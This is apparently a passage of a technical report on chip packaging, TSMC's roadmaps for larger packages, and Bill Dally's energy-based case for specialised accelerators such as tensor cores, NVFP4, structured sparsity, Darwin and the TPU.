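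Nvidia joins two dies in its accelerators because it wants more silicon than fits within the reticle limit, the largest die a lithography machine can print. Yield does not explain the design, because each die is about as large as that limit allows and is therefore as vulnerable to defects as a single large die.

### Blackwell, Rubin and the MI455X

| | Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
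|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 2 | 8 for computing, 4 for memory and connections |
| TSMC process | 4NP | 3-nanometre | N2 and N3 |
| Transistors, without HBM | 208 billion | 336 billion | 320 billion |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |

Rubin is the newest accelerator shipping in quantity. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had shipped Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that links 72 Rubin GPUs. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

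According to Nvidia, Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on the same number of dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that each die covers around 800 square millimetres. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from higher density, which rose from about 130 million transistors per square millimetre in Blackwell to about 210 million in Rubin. The gain from packaging came one generation earlier, when Blackwell added a second die.

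The 1.6-fold gain is larger than the 1.3-fold gain that TSMC gave for a hypothetical mixed chip moved from N5 to N3E. (4NP is a refinement of N5.) It matches the gain for logic alone, even though Rubin also contains a lot of SRAM, so Nvidia probably laid out its circuits more tightly as well. If N3 wafers cost 35 per cent more than N5 wafers, as Patel and Ahmad estimated, each of Rubin's transistors costs about 16 per cent less than one of Blackwell's (1.35 ÷ 1.615 ≈ 0.84). A later price rise of 15 per cent on N3 would reduce that already small saving to about 4 per cent.

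AMD divides its MI455X accelerator into many more pieces, with eight computing dies on N2 and two memory and two input/output dies on N3, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. AMD uses hybrid bonding to stack four computing dies on each memory die. It then uses CoWoS-L to connect the two stacks to each other, to the input/output dies and to the HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The HBM also consists of stacked dies, so the package combines horizontal and vertical connections. AMD expected customers to deploy the accelerator in volume in the second half of 2026.

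The MI455X has 72 per cent more transistors than its predecessor, the MI355X. The MI355X uses up to 1,400 watts, and ServeTheHome puts the MI455X above 2,000. Power per transistor therefore fell by at most 17 per cent, even though the computing dies moved to N2.

Transistor counts for packages also depend on whether they include memory. Rubin's HBM adds about 2.5 trillion transistors to the 336 billion in its logic dies, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The industry has already passed Gelsinger's target of a trillion transistors per package by 2030 if memory is counted, but Rubin's logic dies alone reach about a third of it.

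### TSMC's plans for larger packages

TSMC states package sizes in multiples of the reticle limit, which it puts at about 830 square millimetres. These multiples give the area of the interposer, including the space under the HBM, so only part of that area is available for logic.

| Year | Largest CoWoS package in production | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5 reticles | – |
| 2026 | 5.5 reticles | 2 large computing dies and 8 HBM stacks in Rubin |
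| 2028 (planned) | 14 reticles | about 10 large computing dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 (planned) | more than 14 reticles | 24 HBM stacks |

CoWoS had grown only from 1 to 3.3 reticles over the previous decade, according to TSMC's annual report for 2024, so its area doubled about every six years. From 2024 to 2028, the area is due to double every two years. TSMC has become more ambitious as demand from AI companies has grown. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that the company's previous roadmap stopped at 9.5 reticles.

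A company that filled TSMC's 2028 package with ten dies as dense as Rubin's would fit about 1.7 trillion transistors in it, not counting memory, and reach Gelsinger's target two years early.

Beyond CoWoS, TSMC plans a system called SoW-X for 2029, a single package with the area of 40 reticles, or nearly half a wafer. In June 2026 the company said its wafer-based methods could scale to 58 very large dies in one package (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). If each die were the size of a full reticle, 58 would cover about two-thirds of a 300-millimetre wafer, but TSMC has not announced a product of that size.

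### Heat, power and bending

Dies placed side by side are relatively easy to cool, because a package with five times as much silicon also has about five times as much surface, but the total heat is still large. Ahmad and colleagues describe TSMC's tests of a 3.3-reticle package with four heated dies and eight HBM stacks. With a conventional metal lid and a water-cooled plate, the package could shed about 2 kilowatts, or up to 3 without the lid. TSMC then etched tiny pillars into the backs of the dies and let water flow directly between the pillars. This raised the limit to 5.3 kilowatts, but required eight litres of water a minute and new seals on the package.

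Microsoft has tried a similar method on a working Nvidia processor, with channels cut into the silicon. Thermal resistance, the rise in temperature for each watt of heat, fell by 51 to 60 per cent for the GPU. It fell by only 27 to 37 per cent for the HBM, which still relied on a conventional cold plate. Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations over six months, so reliability looks promising but still needs testing in large data centres.

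Stacking makes cooling harder, because the heat of every layer has to leave through the same surface. AMD puts the MI455X's computing dies on top of the memory dies, which keeps the hottest layer close to the cooler. HBM has many more layers, and while Samsung considers the thermal resistance of 16-layer stacks acceptable, it expects stacks of 20 and 24 layers to need new approaches. One option is to replace the solder between layers with hybrid bonds, which conduct heat better. In Samsung's study, this cut the thermal resistance of an isolated stack by about 19 per cent. In a complete liquid-cooled package with two GPU dies and eight stacks, the improvement was only 7.7 per cent, enough to let the package use about 4 per cent more power at the same temperature. Hybrid bonding improves only part of the heat's path, and the resistance of the rest of the system, including the cooler, rose by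 about 2 per cent.

Power also has to get into the package. At 0.8 volts, a 2-kilowatt processor draws 2,500 amperes, and the energy lost in the wires grows with the square of the current. Bridges between dies increase this loss because current coming up from the substrate has to travel around them. Intel's newest bridge, EMIB-T, has vertical wires that carry power through it. Intel claims that this reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80 per cent.

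Large packages also bend, because silicon expands less than the organic substrate when heated. The larger the package, the further its edges move out of line. Intel showed a test package 240 millimetres square, equal in area to about 67 reticles, but Ahmad and colleagues saw that the sample on display was severely warped.

Nvidia seems to have run into such problems well before that size. It had planned Rubin Ultra, a GPU with four dies and 16 HBM stacks, for 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had switched to a two-die design because of manufacturing concerns. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly scaled back to dual die design* suggests warping as the reason, though this is less certain. The change halves the computing power of each package. Wccftech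 argues that customers will lose nothing, because Nvidia can mount two packages on one board, but signals between the packages would then have to travel over the longer, coarser connections that advanced packaging avoids.

Nvidia's reported retreat is a warning about TSMC's plans for 2028, because a package with ten large computing dies would be a much bigger step than the one Nvidia is said to have abandoned. The problem may lie in the design rather than the number of dies, since AMD has fitted twelve smaller logic dies and twelve HBM stacks into what StorageReview calls the largest chip ever built with CoWoS-L.

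### Too little packaging capacity

TSMC can make packages reliably once a design works, but it has difficulty making enough of them. It reports yields above 98 per cent for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, as reported in Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Supplies were still short in September, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

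Larger packages make the shortage worse because few of them fit on a round wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) reports that a wafer holds only seven packages of Rubin's size, and sometimes as few as four. The wafer has enough area for 15, so at least half of it goes to waste. Even with no waste, a wafer could hold at most six packages of 14 reticles each.

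TSMC is quickly expanding its packaging capacity, which investors quoted by TrendForce expect to reach 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and about 170,000 in 2027. TrendForce expects the worst of the shortage to start easing by 2027. TSMC is also developing rectangular panels, which leave less unused space at the edges, for production in 2028 or 2029. It does not expect them to replace CoWoS for the largest AI processors soon. Packaging may also become more expensive, and equipment for new packaging lines takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

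### Whether this continues Moore's law

AMD's engineers differ on how packaging relates to Moore's Law. Swaminathan's *The next frontier* (2022) presents heterogeneous integration as a way of "enabling Moore's Law". A year later, Wu told a conference that it "is not another Moore's Law", because each technique has its own cost and suits only some products.

By transistor count, Swaminathan has a good case. Moore himself attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth of early chips to larger dies, and now that dies have reached the reticle limit, larger packages can add transistors instead. But wafer size will eventually limit packages too. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 85 reticles, only six times that of the package TSMC plans for 2028. If package area doubled every two years, a package would fill the whole wafer by about 2033. Panels could allow larger packages, but only if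 engineers can keep them from bending.

The evidence on cost supports Wu. A package with ten dies has five times as many transistors as one with two, but it needs five times as much silicon and a larger interposer, so the cost per transistor stays the same or rises. Splitting up a large die can make its transistors cheaper by improving yield, as the example above showed, but a company that has already done so doesn't reduce the cost per transistor further by adding more dies. Today, a single small die in a cheap package would have the lowest cost per component, which was Moore's standard in 1965.

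A chip assembled from several dies can use a different process for each die. SRAM cells are the same size on N5, N3E and N2, although N2 fits about 10 per cent more memory into the same area than N3. Most estimates put the price of an N2 wafer 10 to 50 per cent above that of an N3 wafer, so moving a block of SRAM from N2 to N3 saves between nothing and about 27 per cent of its cost. Analogue circuits hardly shrink, so moving them saves 9 to 33 per cent. AMD's choice of N3 for the MI455X's memory and input/output dies is consistent with this reasoning.

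A company can make most of these savings only once. Each new node widens the price gap with older processes a little, and designers can move a few more functions to those processes, but the company still has to pay the newest node's price for the remaining logic. Swaminathan expected the cost per transistor to stop falling within a few years and offered chiplets as a way to cope.

The effect on energy depends on what the package replaces. If a company joins chips that used to sit in separate packages, the wires become much shorter and each bit takes less energy to send. Wu lists energy savings among the benefits of V-Cache, since the processor fetches less data from outside. TSMC says that moving the optical components of light-based connections from the circuit board into the package doubles their power efficiency, and it planned to start producing this version in 2026. But if a company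 splits a single die into several, signals that once stayed on that die have to cross to another, which usually takes more energy.

Shorter wires also do not reduce the energy a transistor uses when it computes, and designers tend to use the energy saved on wiring to move more data. Samsung expects HBM4E, the next version of the memory, to use 86 per cent more power than HBM3E. HBM4E has twice as many data connections and runs each one faster, so it can move more than twice as much data, and the energy per bit should fall by at least 7 per cent.

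## Dally's energy measurements and the case for specialised architectures

Bill Dally argues that the energy a chip uses to compute and move data limits computing more than the number of transistors does, and that a chip built for one class of computation wastes far less energy than a general-purpose processor. Several comparisons support him. In each, the specialised chip used less energy even though its manufacturing process was no newer than its rival's, and in one case was three nodes older. Its advantage in energy ranged from about tenfold to 26,000-fold. The largest figure comes from a comparison with a general-purpose processor. The advantage over a recent GPU is much smaller, because GPUs are already specialised.

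### From parallel processors to specialised ones

Dally joined Nvidia in January 2009 after 12 years at Stanford University, according to the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026). In the spring of 2010 he published a column in *Forbes*. The Kurzweil Library's *Life After Moore's Law* (2010) quotes its main claim, that the industry had "reached the limit of what is possible" with serial processors, which are designed to run one sequence of instructions as fast as they can. Dally blamed the end of what he called power scaling, also known as Dennard scaling. insideHPC's *Bill Dally on Moore's Law* reproduces passages in which he wrote that doubling the transistors in a serial processor adds little performance and uses a great deal of energy. He thought that joining a few conventional cores would not be enough, and compared it to building an aeroplane by "putting wings on a train". He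 wanted many small cores instead, each designed to save energy.

In HotHardware's *NVIDIA VP Declares CPU Scaling, Moore's Law, Dead*, Joel Hruska objected that Dally had redefined the law. Moore had predicted the number of transistors on a chip, not processor performance, so slower performance growth could not refute him. The objection was fair. According to Guru3D's *NVIDIA VP Bill Dally claims Moore's Law is dead*, Dally also wrote that parallel computing "can resurrect Moore's Law", which makes sense only if the law is about performance. His remedy also relied on the transistor count continuing to rise. He expected four times as many transistors every three years, enough to more than triple performance at the same power. TSMC's chip density now grows by only about a quarter every three years.

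Hruska also objected that many programs cannot run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction of a task has to run serially, the greatest possible speedup is one divided by that fraction. A task that is one-eighth serial can never run more than eight times faster, as Google's Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*. They also show that the performance of single processor cores on standard tests, which had once grown by 52 per cent a year, was growing by only about 3 per cent a year by 2018. Dally was therefore right in 2010 that serial processors had little room left to improve, although he used the wrong name for the problem.

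Three years later, in a June 2013 keynote, he instead said that Moore's law was alive and well because transistor counts were still doubling, but that performance no longer followed (Melonakos, 2013, *ISC 2013 Keynote by Bill Dally of NVIDIA*). The obstacle was energy, and communication across a chip used much more of it than arithmetic did. Supercomputer designers were then aiming for exascale, a billion billion operations a second, and needed processors 25 times more efficient. Dally expected only a tenth of that improvement to come from manufacturing by 2020. In an undated abstract from the same era, *The Challenge of Future High-Performance Computing*, he wrote that energy per operation had to fall by a factor of 100, with a factor of 4 coming from better manufacturing and 25 from everything else.

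In his October 2019 slides, *The Future of Computing*, Dally (2019) again declared that "Moore's Law is Dead" and said that process technology no longer helps. As a claim about density this was premature, since TSMC's density doubled about every 2.3 years between 2015 and 2020, but the talk was about performance per watt. His remedy had changed from large numbers of efficient cores to accelerators. In the abstract of a later keynote, *Sustainable High-Performance Computing via Domain-Specific Accelerators*, he estimated that specialised engines could be 10 to 10,000 times better than a general-purpose central processing unit (CPU).

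Dally gave the latest version of his argument in Singapore on 20 May 2026, in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026). He called Moore's law "largely dead" and attributed little of a 5,000-fold rise in GPU performance over 12 years to manufacturing. *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (NUS Computing, 2026) quotes him as seeing "diminishing returns" from smaller transistors, which is easier to defend than the claim on his 2019 slide. Over sixteen years Dally has changed his verdict on Moore's law more than once, but he has always treated energy as the limit on performance.

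### What each operation costs

The energy figures behind the argument come from Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) argued that once voltages stopped falling, power replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialised engines. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces Horowitz's figures for a 45-nanometre process and adds one for a large on-chip memory.

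| Operation at 45 nm | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
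| Read 32 bits from a small memory nearby (8 kilobytes) | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a memory spread across the chip | 50 |
| Read 32 bits from external DRAM | 640 |

Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers and adding the result to a total takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one of those numbers from external memory takes about 140 times as much energy. These figures are for a manufacturing process that is nearly two decades old, and current circuits use much less energy, so the ratios matter more than the values.

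Dally generalises from the last three rows that each step outwards, from a small local memory to the whole chip and then to external memory, takes about ten times more energy because the data travels further. A large on-chip memory consists of many small blocks, so reading a word from it still takes 5 picojoules in the block itself. The other 45 picojoules are used to carry the address to the block and the data back. Even inside the block, Dally says, nearly all the energy goes on moving bits along wires, and almost none on reading the cell.

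Newer figures broadly fit the rule. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020), in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, give the energy needed to access each bit at 14 nanometres. For a 32-bit word, this works out at 1.6 picojoules from a small memory, about 22 from a 100-megabyte on-chip memory and 128 from low-power DRAM, so the energy rises by a factor of about 14 and then about 6. Faster DRAM still used about 640 picojoules a word.

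The same article explains why a new node helps less than it used to. The energy used by logic and small memories falls in proportion to feature size, but sending a bit one millimetre still takes roughly 0.1 picojoules. At 14 nanometres an 8-bit addition takes 0.01 picojoules, so moving the 8-bit result one millimetre takes 80 times as much energy as computing it. Each further shrink reduces only the smaller of these two amounts. This also gives Gargini some support, because stacking dies shortens the wires, and Dally lists three-dimensional memory among the improvements he wants.

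### Instruction overhead

A programmable processor also uses energy before it calculates anything, because it has to fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that these steps take about 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometre GPU. A 16-bit multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses about 20 times as much energy as the calculation.

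Nvidia's solution was to make each instruction do more. One new instruction multiplied four pairs of numbers and added up the results. In 2017 the company's Volta GPU introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, but the processor incurs the 30-picojoule overhead only once. The next generation, Turing, added a version for eight-by-eight matrices of 8-bit integers. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions tensor cores.

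| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead ÷ arithmetic | Overhead as share of total | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four-pair product and sum | 8 | 6 | 500% | 83% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix multiply | 128 | 110 | 27% | 21% | 1.1 |
| 8-bit matrix multiply | 1,024 | 160 | 19% | 16% | 0.19 |

Dally usually presents this as a fall from 2,000 per cent to 500, then 22, then 16, and in Singapore he added that the GPUs Nvidia ships today are at about 11 per cent. That series mixes two measures. The first two figures compare the overhead with the arithmetic, while 22 and 16 match the overhead's share of the total. Measured consistently, the overhead fell from 2,000 per cent of the arithmetic to 19 per cent with the 8-bit matrix instruction, or from 95 per cent of the total to 16 per cent. Even so, the total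 energy per operation for 16-bit numbers fell by a factor of about 14, with no change in the transistors.

These figures are estimates based on Horowitz's table, not measurements from a working GPU. Dally's 2019 slides gave 130 and 230 picojoules for the two matrix instructions, compared with 110 and 160 in 2023, but the conclusion is the same with either pair.

The overhead is far worse on a CPU, which guesses what the program will do next, reorders instructions and discards work when it guesses wrongly. Dally, Turakhia and Han report that a 32-bit addition needs 0.063 picojoules, while an ARM Cortex-A15, a processor core for phones, uses 250 or more to execute an add instruction, about 4,000 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of core. Measurements from 2015, which DeHon (2017) reproduces in course slides, put a simple integer instruction at 200 to 450 picojoules on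 the A15 but only 50 to 80 on the simpler Cortex-A7. Even the lower A7 figure is about 800 times the energy of the addition.

Once a designer has removed most of the overhead and kept the data close by, arithmetic becomes the largest single use of energy. It took 47 per cent of the energy in an experimental neural-network accelerator that Dally's group built. Further savings therefore had to come from arithmetic that used less energy.

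### Number formats

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 32-bit numbers need 1,024 combinations and two 8-bit numbers need 64, a ratio of 16. Horowitz's energy figures for integer multiplication, 3.1 and 0.2 picojoules, have almost the same ratio. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, but cuts the energy needed to store or move a number only by half.

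Using fewer bits improves a whole chip less than it improves the chip's multipliers. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the speed of its Blackwell GPUs in several formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles it again on the first version of the chip and triples it on the second. These are gains in speed rather than energy, but neither halving gives a full fourfold gain.

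Shorter numbers are less accurate. A 4-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To store a neural network's weights in this format, software divides them by a scale factor that brings them into range, rounds them, and keeps the factor so that the chip can reverse the division.

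Sharing each factor among fewer weights can reduce rounding error. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 3.0. A single factor for the whole layer would have to be 0.5, because 3.0 divided by 0.5 is 6, the largest value available. A weight of 0.11 then becomes 0.22, which rounds to zero. But if that weight belongs to a small group whose largest member is 0.3, the group's own factor is 0.05. The weight becomes 2.2 and rounds to 2, and multiplying by the factor gives 0.10. Giving each small group its own factor is called vector scaling, which Dally's group published in 2021.

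In NVFP4, the 4-bit format in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit per number, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number. A second, 32-bit factor covers the whole matrix and keeps the 8-bit factors within the range they can represent. MXFP4, an older 4-bit format, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors, so the largest scaled number in a group often falls well short of the format's maximum of 6.

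Optimal clipping addresses the same problem by giving up on the extremes. Most weights in a network lie close to zero and a few lie far out. If the format has to cover the outliers, its few values are widely spaced and every ordinary weight suffers a large rounding error. Dally proposes to cut the range off at some limit s and treat everything beyond it as s. For a format with B bits and evenly spaced values, the average squared error is:

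error = s² ÷ (3 × 4^B) × (share of values within s) + (average of (|x| − s)², counting only values beyond s)

The first term is the rounding error and the second is the clipping error. Lowering the limit s reduces the first and increases the second, and the best limit is the point where a further small cut would add as much clipping error as it removes rounding error. Halving s divides the rounding term by four, as does adding a bit. In Dally's example, cutting the range from ±0.8 to ±0.2 therefore reduces the rounding error as much as two extra bits would. After accounting for the clipping error, he estimates the gain at almost two bits, so four bits with clipping are nearly as accurate as six without it. Software can find the best limit for weights in advance. Activations, the intermediate results, change with every input, so the chip needs a fast approximation for them.

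Dally says optimal clipping is part of what makes NVFP4 work, but Nvidia's published recipe for training in the format does not use it. The recipe scales the largest number in each group to 6, so nothing gets clipped. Small groups may have made clipping less necessary, since an outlier can reduce the precision of only the 15 other numbers that share its scale factor.

The recipe needs several other techniques. One is to round gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) up or down at random, with the odds set so that the errors average out. Another, used in part of the calculation, is to mix numbers in groups of 16, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), also from Nvidia, describes these additions as important for training at larger scales.

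*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a test of 4-bit training, using a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The 4-bit version scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for an 8-bit version. It did worse on programming, with 56.7 per cent against 59.5. Its prediction error was within 1 per cent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and a little over 1.5 per cent higher by the end. Nvidia kept attention in higher precision, along with 16 per cent of the linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication and which it kept in 16-bit numbers. When it converted every linear layer to 4 bits, training failed. The experiment is good evidence that 4-bit training can preserve accuracy if parts of the model stay in higher precision, but Nvidia did not set out to measure how much time or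 energy it saves.

Dally also favours logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. To multiply two of them, a circuit adds the exponents, as a slide rule does. In his 4-bit example the worst rounding error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for floating point and 33 per cent for integers. Addition is harder because the chip has to convert the numbers first. To reduce the number of conversions, the chip can sort thousands of products by the fractional part of their exponents, add up each group and convert only the totals. He admits the idea has had little commercial success, because floating point is almost as good and engineers know it well.

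### Structured sparsity

In 2015 Dally and his student Song Han showed that they could remove most of the connections in a neural network, retrain the rest and lose no accuracy. A chip that skipped the missing weights would save arithmetic and memory, but Dally found over the next four or five years that this was hard to achieve. Ordinary matrix hardware is efficient because numbers arrive in a regular order. Scattered zeros disrupt that order, and tracking them uses energy. On a conventional processor, according to Dally, Turakhia and Han, this tracking cancels the benefit unless fewer than 1 per cent of the weights remain. Pruned networks typically keep 10 to 30 per cent.

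One of Dally's failed designs, SCNN, multiplied all the non-zero inputs by all the non-zero weights and sorted out the products afterwards. In Singapore he called this "exactly the wrong thing to do". The product of two 4-bit numbers has eight bits, so the design moved the data after multiplication had doubled its width.

Structured sparsity succeeded because it puts the zeros in a regular pattern. In every group of four weights, software sets the two smallest to zero, then retrains the network to compensate. The chip stores the other two with labels that give their positions, uses the labels to select the matching inputs, and does a normal dense multiplication of half the size. All Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since Ampere, the generation before the H100, have supported this.

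Nvidia counts this sparsity as a doubling of performance, but only networks pruned to the pattern benefit. Dally's slide for the H100 lists two speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, 2,000 trillion operations a second for dense networks and 4,000 trillion for sparse ones. The saving in memory also shrinks as weights get shorter, because each weight kept still needs a two-bit label for its position in the group of four. A group takes up 36 bits instead of 64 with 16-bit weights, a saving of 44 per cent, but 12 bits instead of 16 with 4-bit weights, a saving of 25 per cent.

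### Changing the algorithm to suit the chip

Programmers have tuned existing software to the strengths of conventional processors, so moving it unchanged to an accelerator often gains little. Dally's main example is Darwin, an accelerator for genomics that he designed with Yatish Turakhia and Gill Bejerano. Sequencing machines produce fragments of DNA about 10,000 letters long, and software has to work out where each belongs in a genome. It first filters the genome for likely positions, then aligns the fragment with the genome at each one, letter by letter.

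GraphMap, a standard program for the task, filters very thoroughly to leave only a handful of candidates to align, which is sensible on a CPU. Special hardware can make alignment extremely fast but does little for filtering, which mostly waits for external memory. Building hardware for GraphMap's method would have made it only four or five times faster.

Dally's team replaced the algorithm instead. Theirs filters roughly and leaves over a thousand candidates to align. In software it ran 2.1 times slower than GraphMap. Hardware for alignment then made it 380 times faster, four memory channels 3.9 times, and moving the filter's counters into on-chip memory 15.6 times. Running the two stages at the same time gave a final factor of 1.4. Altogether:

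380 × 3.9 × 15.6 × 1.4 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 15,400

Dally rounds this to 15,000. The alignment step alone became 150,000 times faster, but memory limited the complete program to a tenth of that speedup. Such gains also require a better-suited algorithm, which may not exist for every problem.

### Comparisons that hold manufacturing constant

The best test of Dally's position is to compare a specialised chip with a more general one made on a similar process, because any advantage must then come from design.

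| Specialised chip | Compared with | Advantage in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin's alignment unit, 40 nm | Intel server CPU, 14 nm | 26,000 times |
| Google's first TPU, 28 nm | Intel CPU at 22 nm and Nvidia K80 GPU at 28 nm | 30 to 80 times |
| Nvidia test chip, 5 nm | Nvidia H100 GPU, 5 nm | about 10 times |

Darwin was built on a process three nodes older than the CPU's. For each step of the alignment, the CPU needed 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules, while Darwin needed one cycle and 3.1 picojoules, about 26,000 times less energy. Darwin used only 0.3 picojoules for the calculation and the rest to store a 4-bit result in memory. If the energy used by logic and small memories falls in proportion to feature size, moving Darwin to 14 nanometres would have cut its energy use by a further factor of about three, which is small compared with the existing difference. The CPU program did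 not use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, so a better-tuned version would have narrowed the gap but could not have closed it.

An old process can be the better choice for a product like this. Dally, Turakhia and Han calculate that 40 nanometres gives the lowest total cost for assembling 100,000 genomes, and that designing for 16 nanometres pays off only at around a million. They estimate that assembling a genome on a CPU costs about $1,500, so a custom 65-nanometre chip is worthwhile for as few as 10,000 genomes.

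Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has been tested on real work. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search a day per user would double the computing its data centres needed. The first TPU went into service in 2015 and ran trained networks but did not train them. Jouppi and colleagues measured it on six applications that represented 95 per cent of its workload and found it 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU. The TPU's core is a grid of 65,536 multipliers. Numbers pass from each multiplier to the next, so the chip rarely reads the same value from memory twice. Control circuits take up 2 per cent of the die.

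Part of the gain came from number formats, since the TPU multiplied 8-bit integers while the K80 worked in floating point. By Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes about a nineteenth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point one. Google was also evaluating its own chip, though the K80 was a reasonable comparison. It came out six months before the TPU entered service, and the newer Nvidia GPUs of the time lacked the memory error checks that Google requires.

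That result is out of date because the K80 had no matrix instructions. Dally, Turakhia and Han estimate that a GPU with such instructions spends 77 per cent of its energy on arithmetic in 16-bit matrix multiplication, and 87 per cent with 8-bit integers. A dedicated chip could therefore save at most 23 per cent of the energy in the first case and 13 per cent in the second. They concede that it might also manage its on-chip memory better and would not have to carry a GPU's unused circuits. Google evidently thinks a separate design is worthwhile, as it has kept developing TPUs. Google Cloud reports, from data gathered in January 2026, that its Ironwood model causes 3.7 times less carbon emission per operation than the earlier TPU v5p.

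The third comparison, between an Nvidia test chip and the H100, is the most recent and the least even. The test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt on BERT, an early language model, with almost no loss of accuracy. It combined 4-bit numbers with vector scaling, which added only 0.8 per cent to its energy use in one test. Dally gives 9 trillion operations a second per watt for the H100, although the figures on the same slide (4,000 trillion operations a second at 700 watts) work out at 5.7 trillion.

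The conditions favoured the test chip. It used 4-bit numbers, while the H100 used 8-bit ones, and half of its inputs were zeros. It also ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, running at 0.67 volts would roughly halve its efficiency. The chip covers 0.153 square millimetres and can perform only about 0.3 trillion operations a second at its slowest clock speed, while the H100 is a complete product with external memory and links to other chips. The result shows that Dally's techniques work in silicon, but a full-sized accelerator built the same way would gain much less than tenfold.

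### The risk of specialising too far

An accelerator can become useless when the task changes. In *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing*, Chi, Qiao and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that designing a 7-nanometre chip costs nearly $300 million, and note that it usually takes more than 18 months to produce the first chips. In a fast-moving field, new algorithms can make the design outdated before it is ready. Chi and colleagues recommend field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can reconfigure in seconds, though they accept that these are less efficient than fixed designs.

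Dally met the problem in the 1980s, when he helped to build a machine for simulating chip designs. It ran 300 times faster than a general-purpose computer of the day but could do only one kind of simulation. Its successor, MARS, had programmable elements, so it could handle other simulations and even speech recognition, and it was still about 200 times faster than a contemporary computer. Engineers found it useful enough to rebuild in five generations of manufacturing technology.

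Dally applies the same lesson to GPUs by adding specialised instructions to a programmable chip. Most of the work in designing a processor goes into its memory system and internal network, which new instructions can share. This strategy also suits Nvidia, which sells programmable chips, but it has an engineering basis in the estimate that a dedicated chip could save at most 13 to 23 per cent on matrix multiplication.

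In Singapore he distinguished between two kinds of restriction. Every designer has to decide how much of a chip to devote to arithmetic and how much to memory bandwidth, and a program that needs a different balance will leave part of the chip idle. That cannot be helped. A chip that could multiply only matrices of one size, or that had one method of attention wired into it, would give up flexibility and gain nothing in return. (Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word to the earlier ones.)

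His example was DeepSeek V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Google had used the idea for years, but few of the largest language models had. DeepSeek also changed attention by compressing the data it uses, which considerably reduced the arithmetic. Both changes let the model match its rivals with fewer operations. A chip hardwired for the older kind of attention could not have benefited from the new one, while programmable GPUs needed only new software.

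## Where a decade of GPU gains came from

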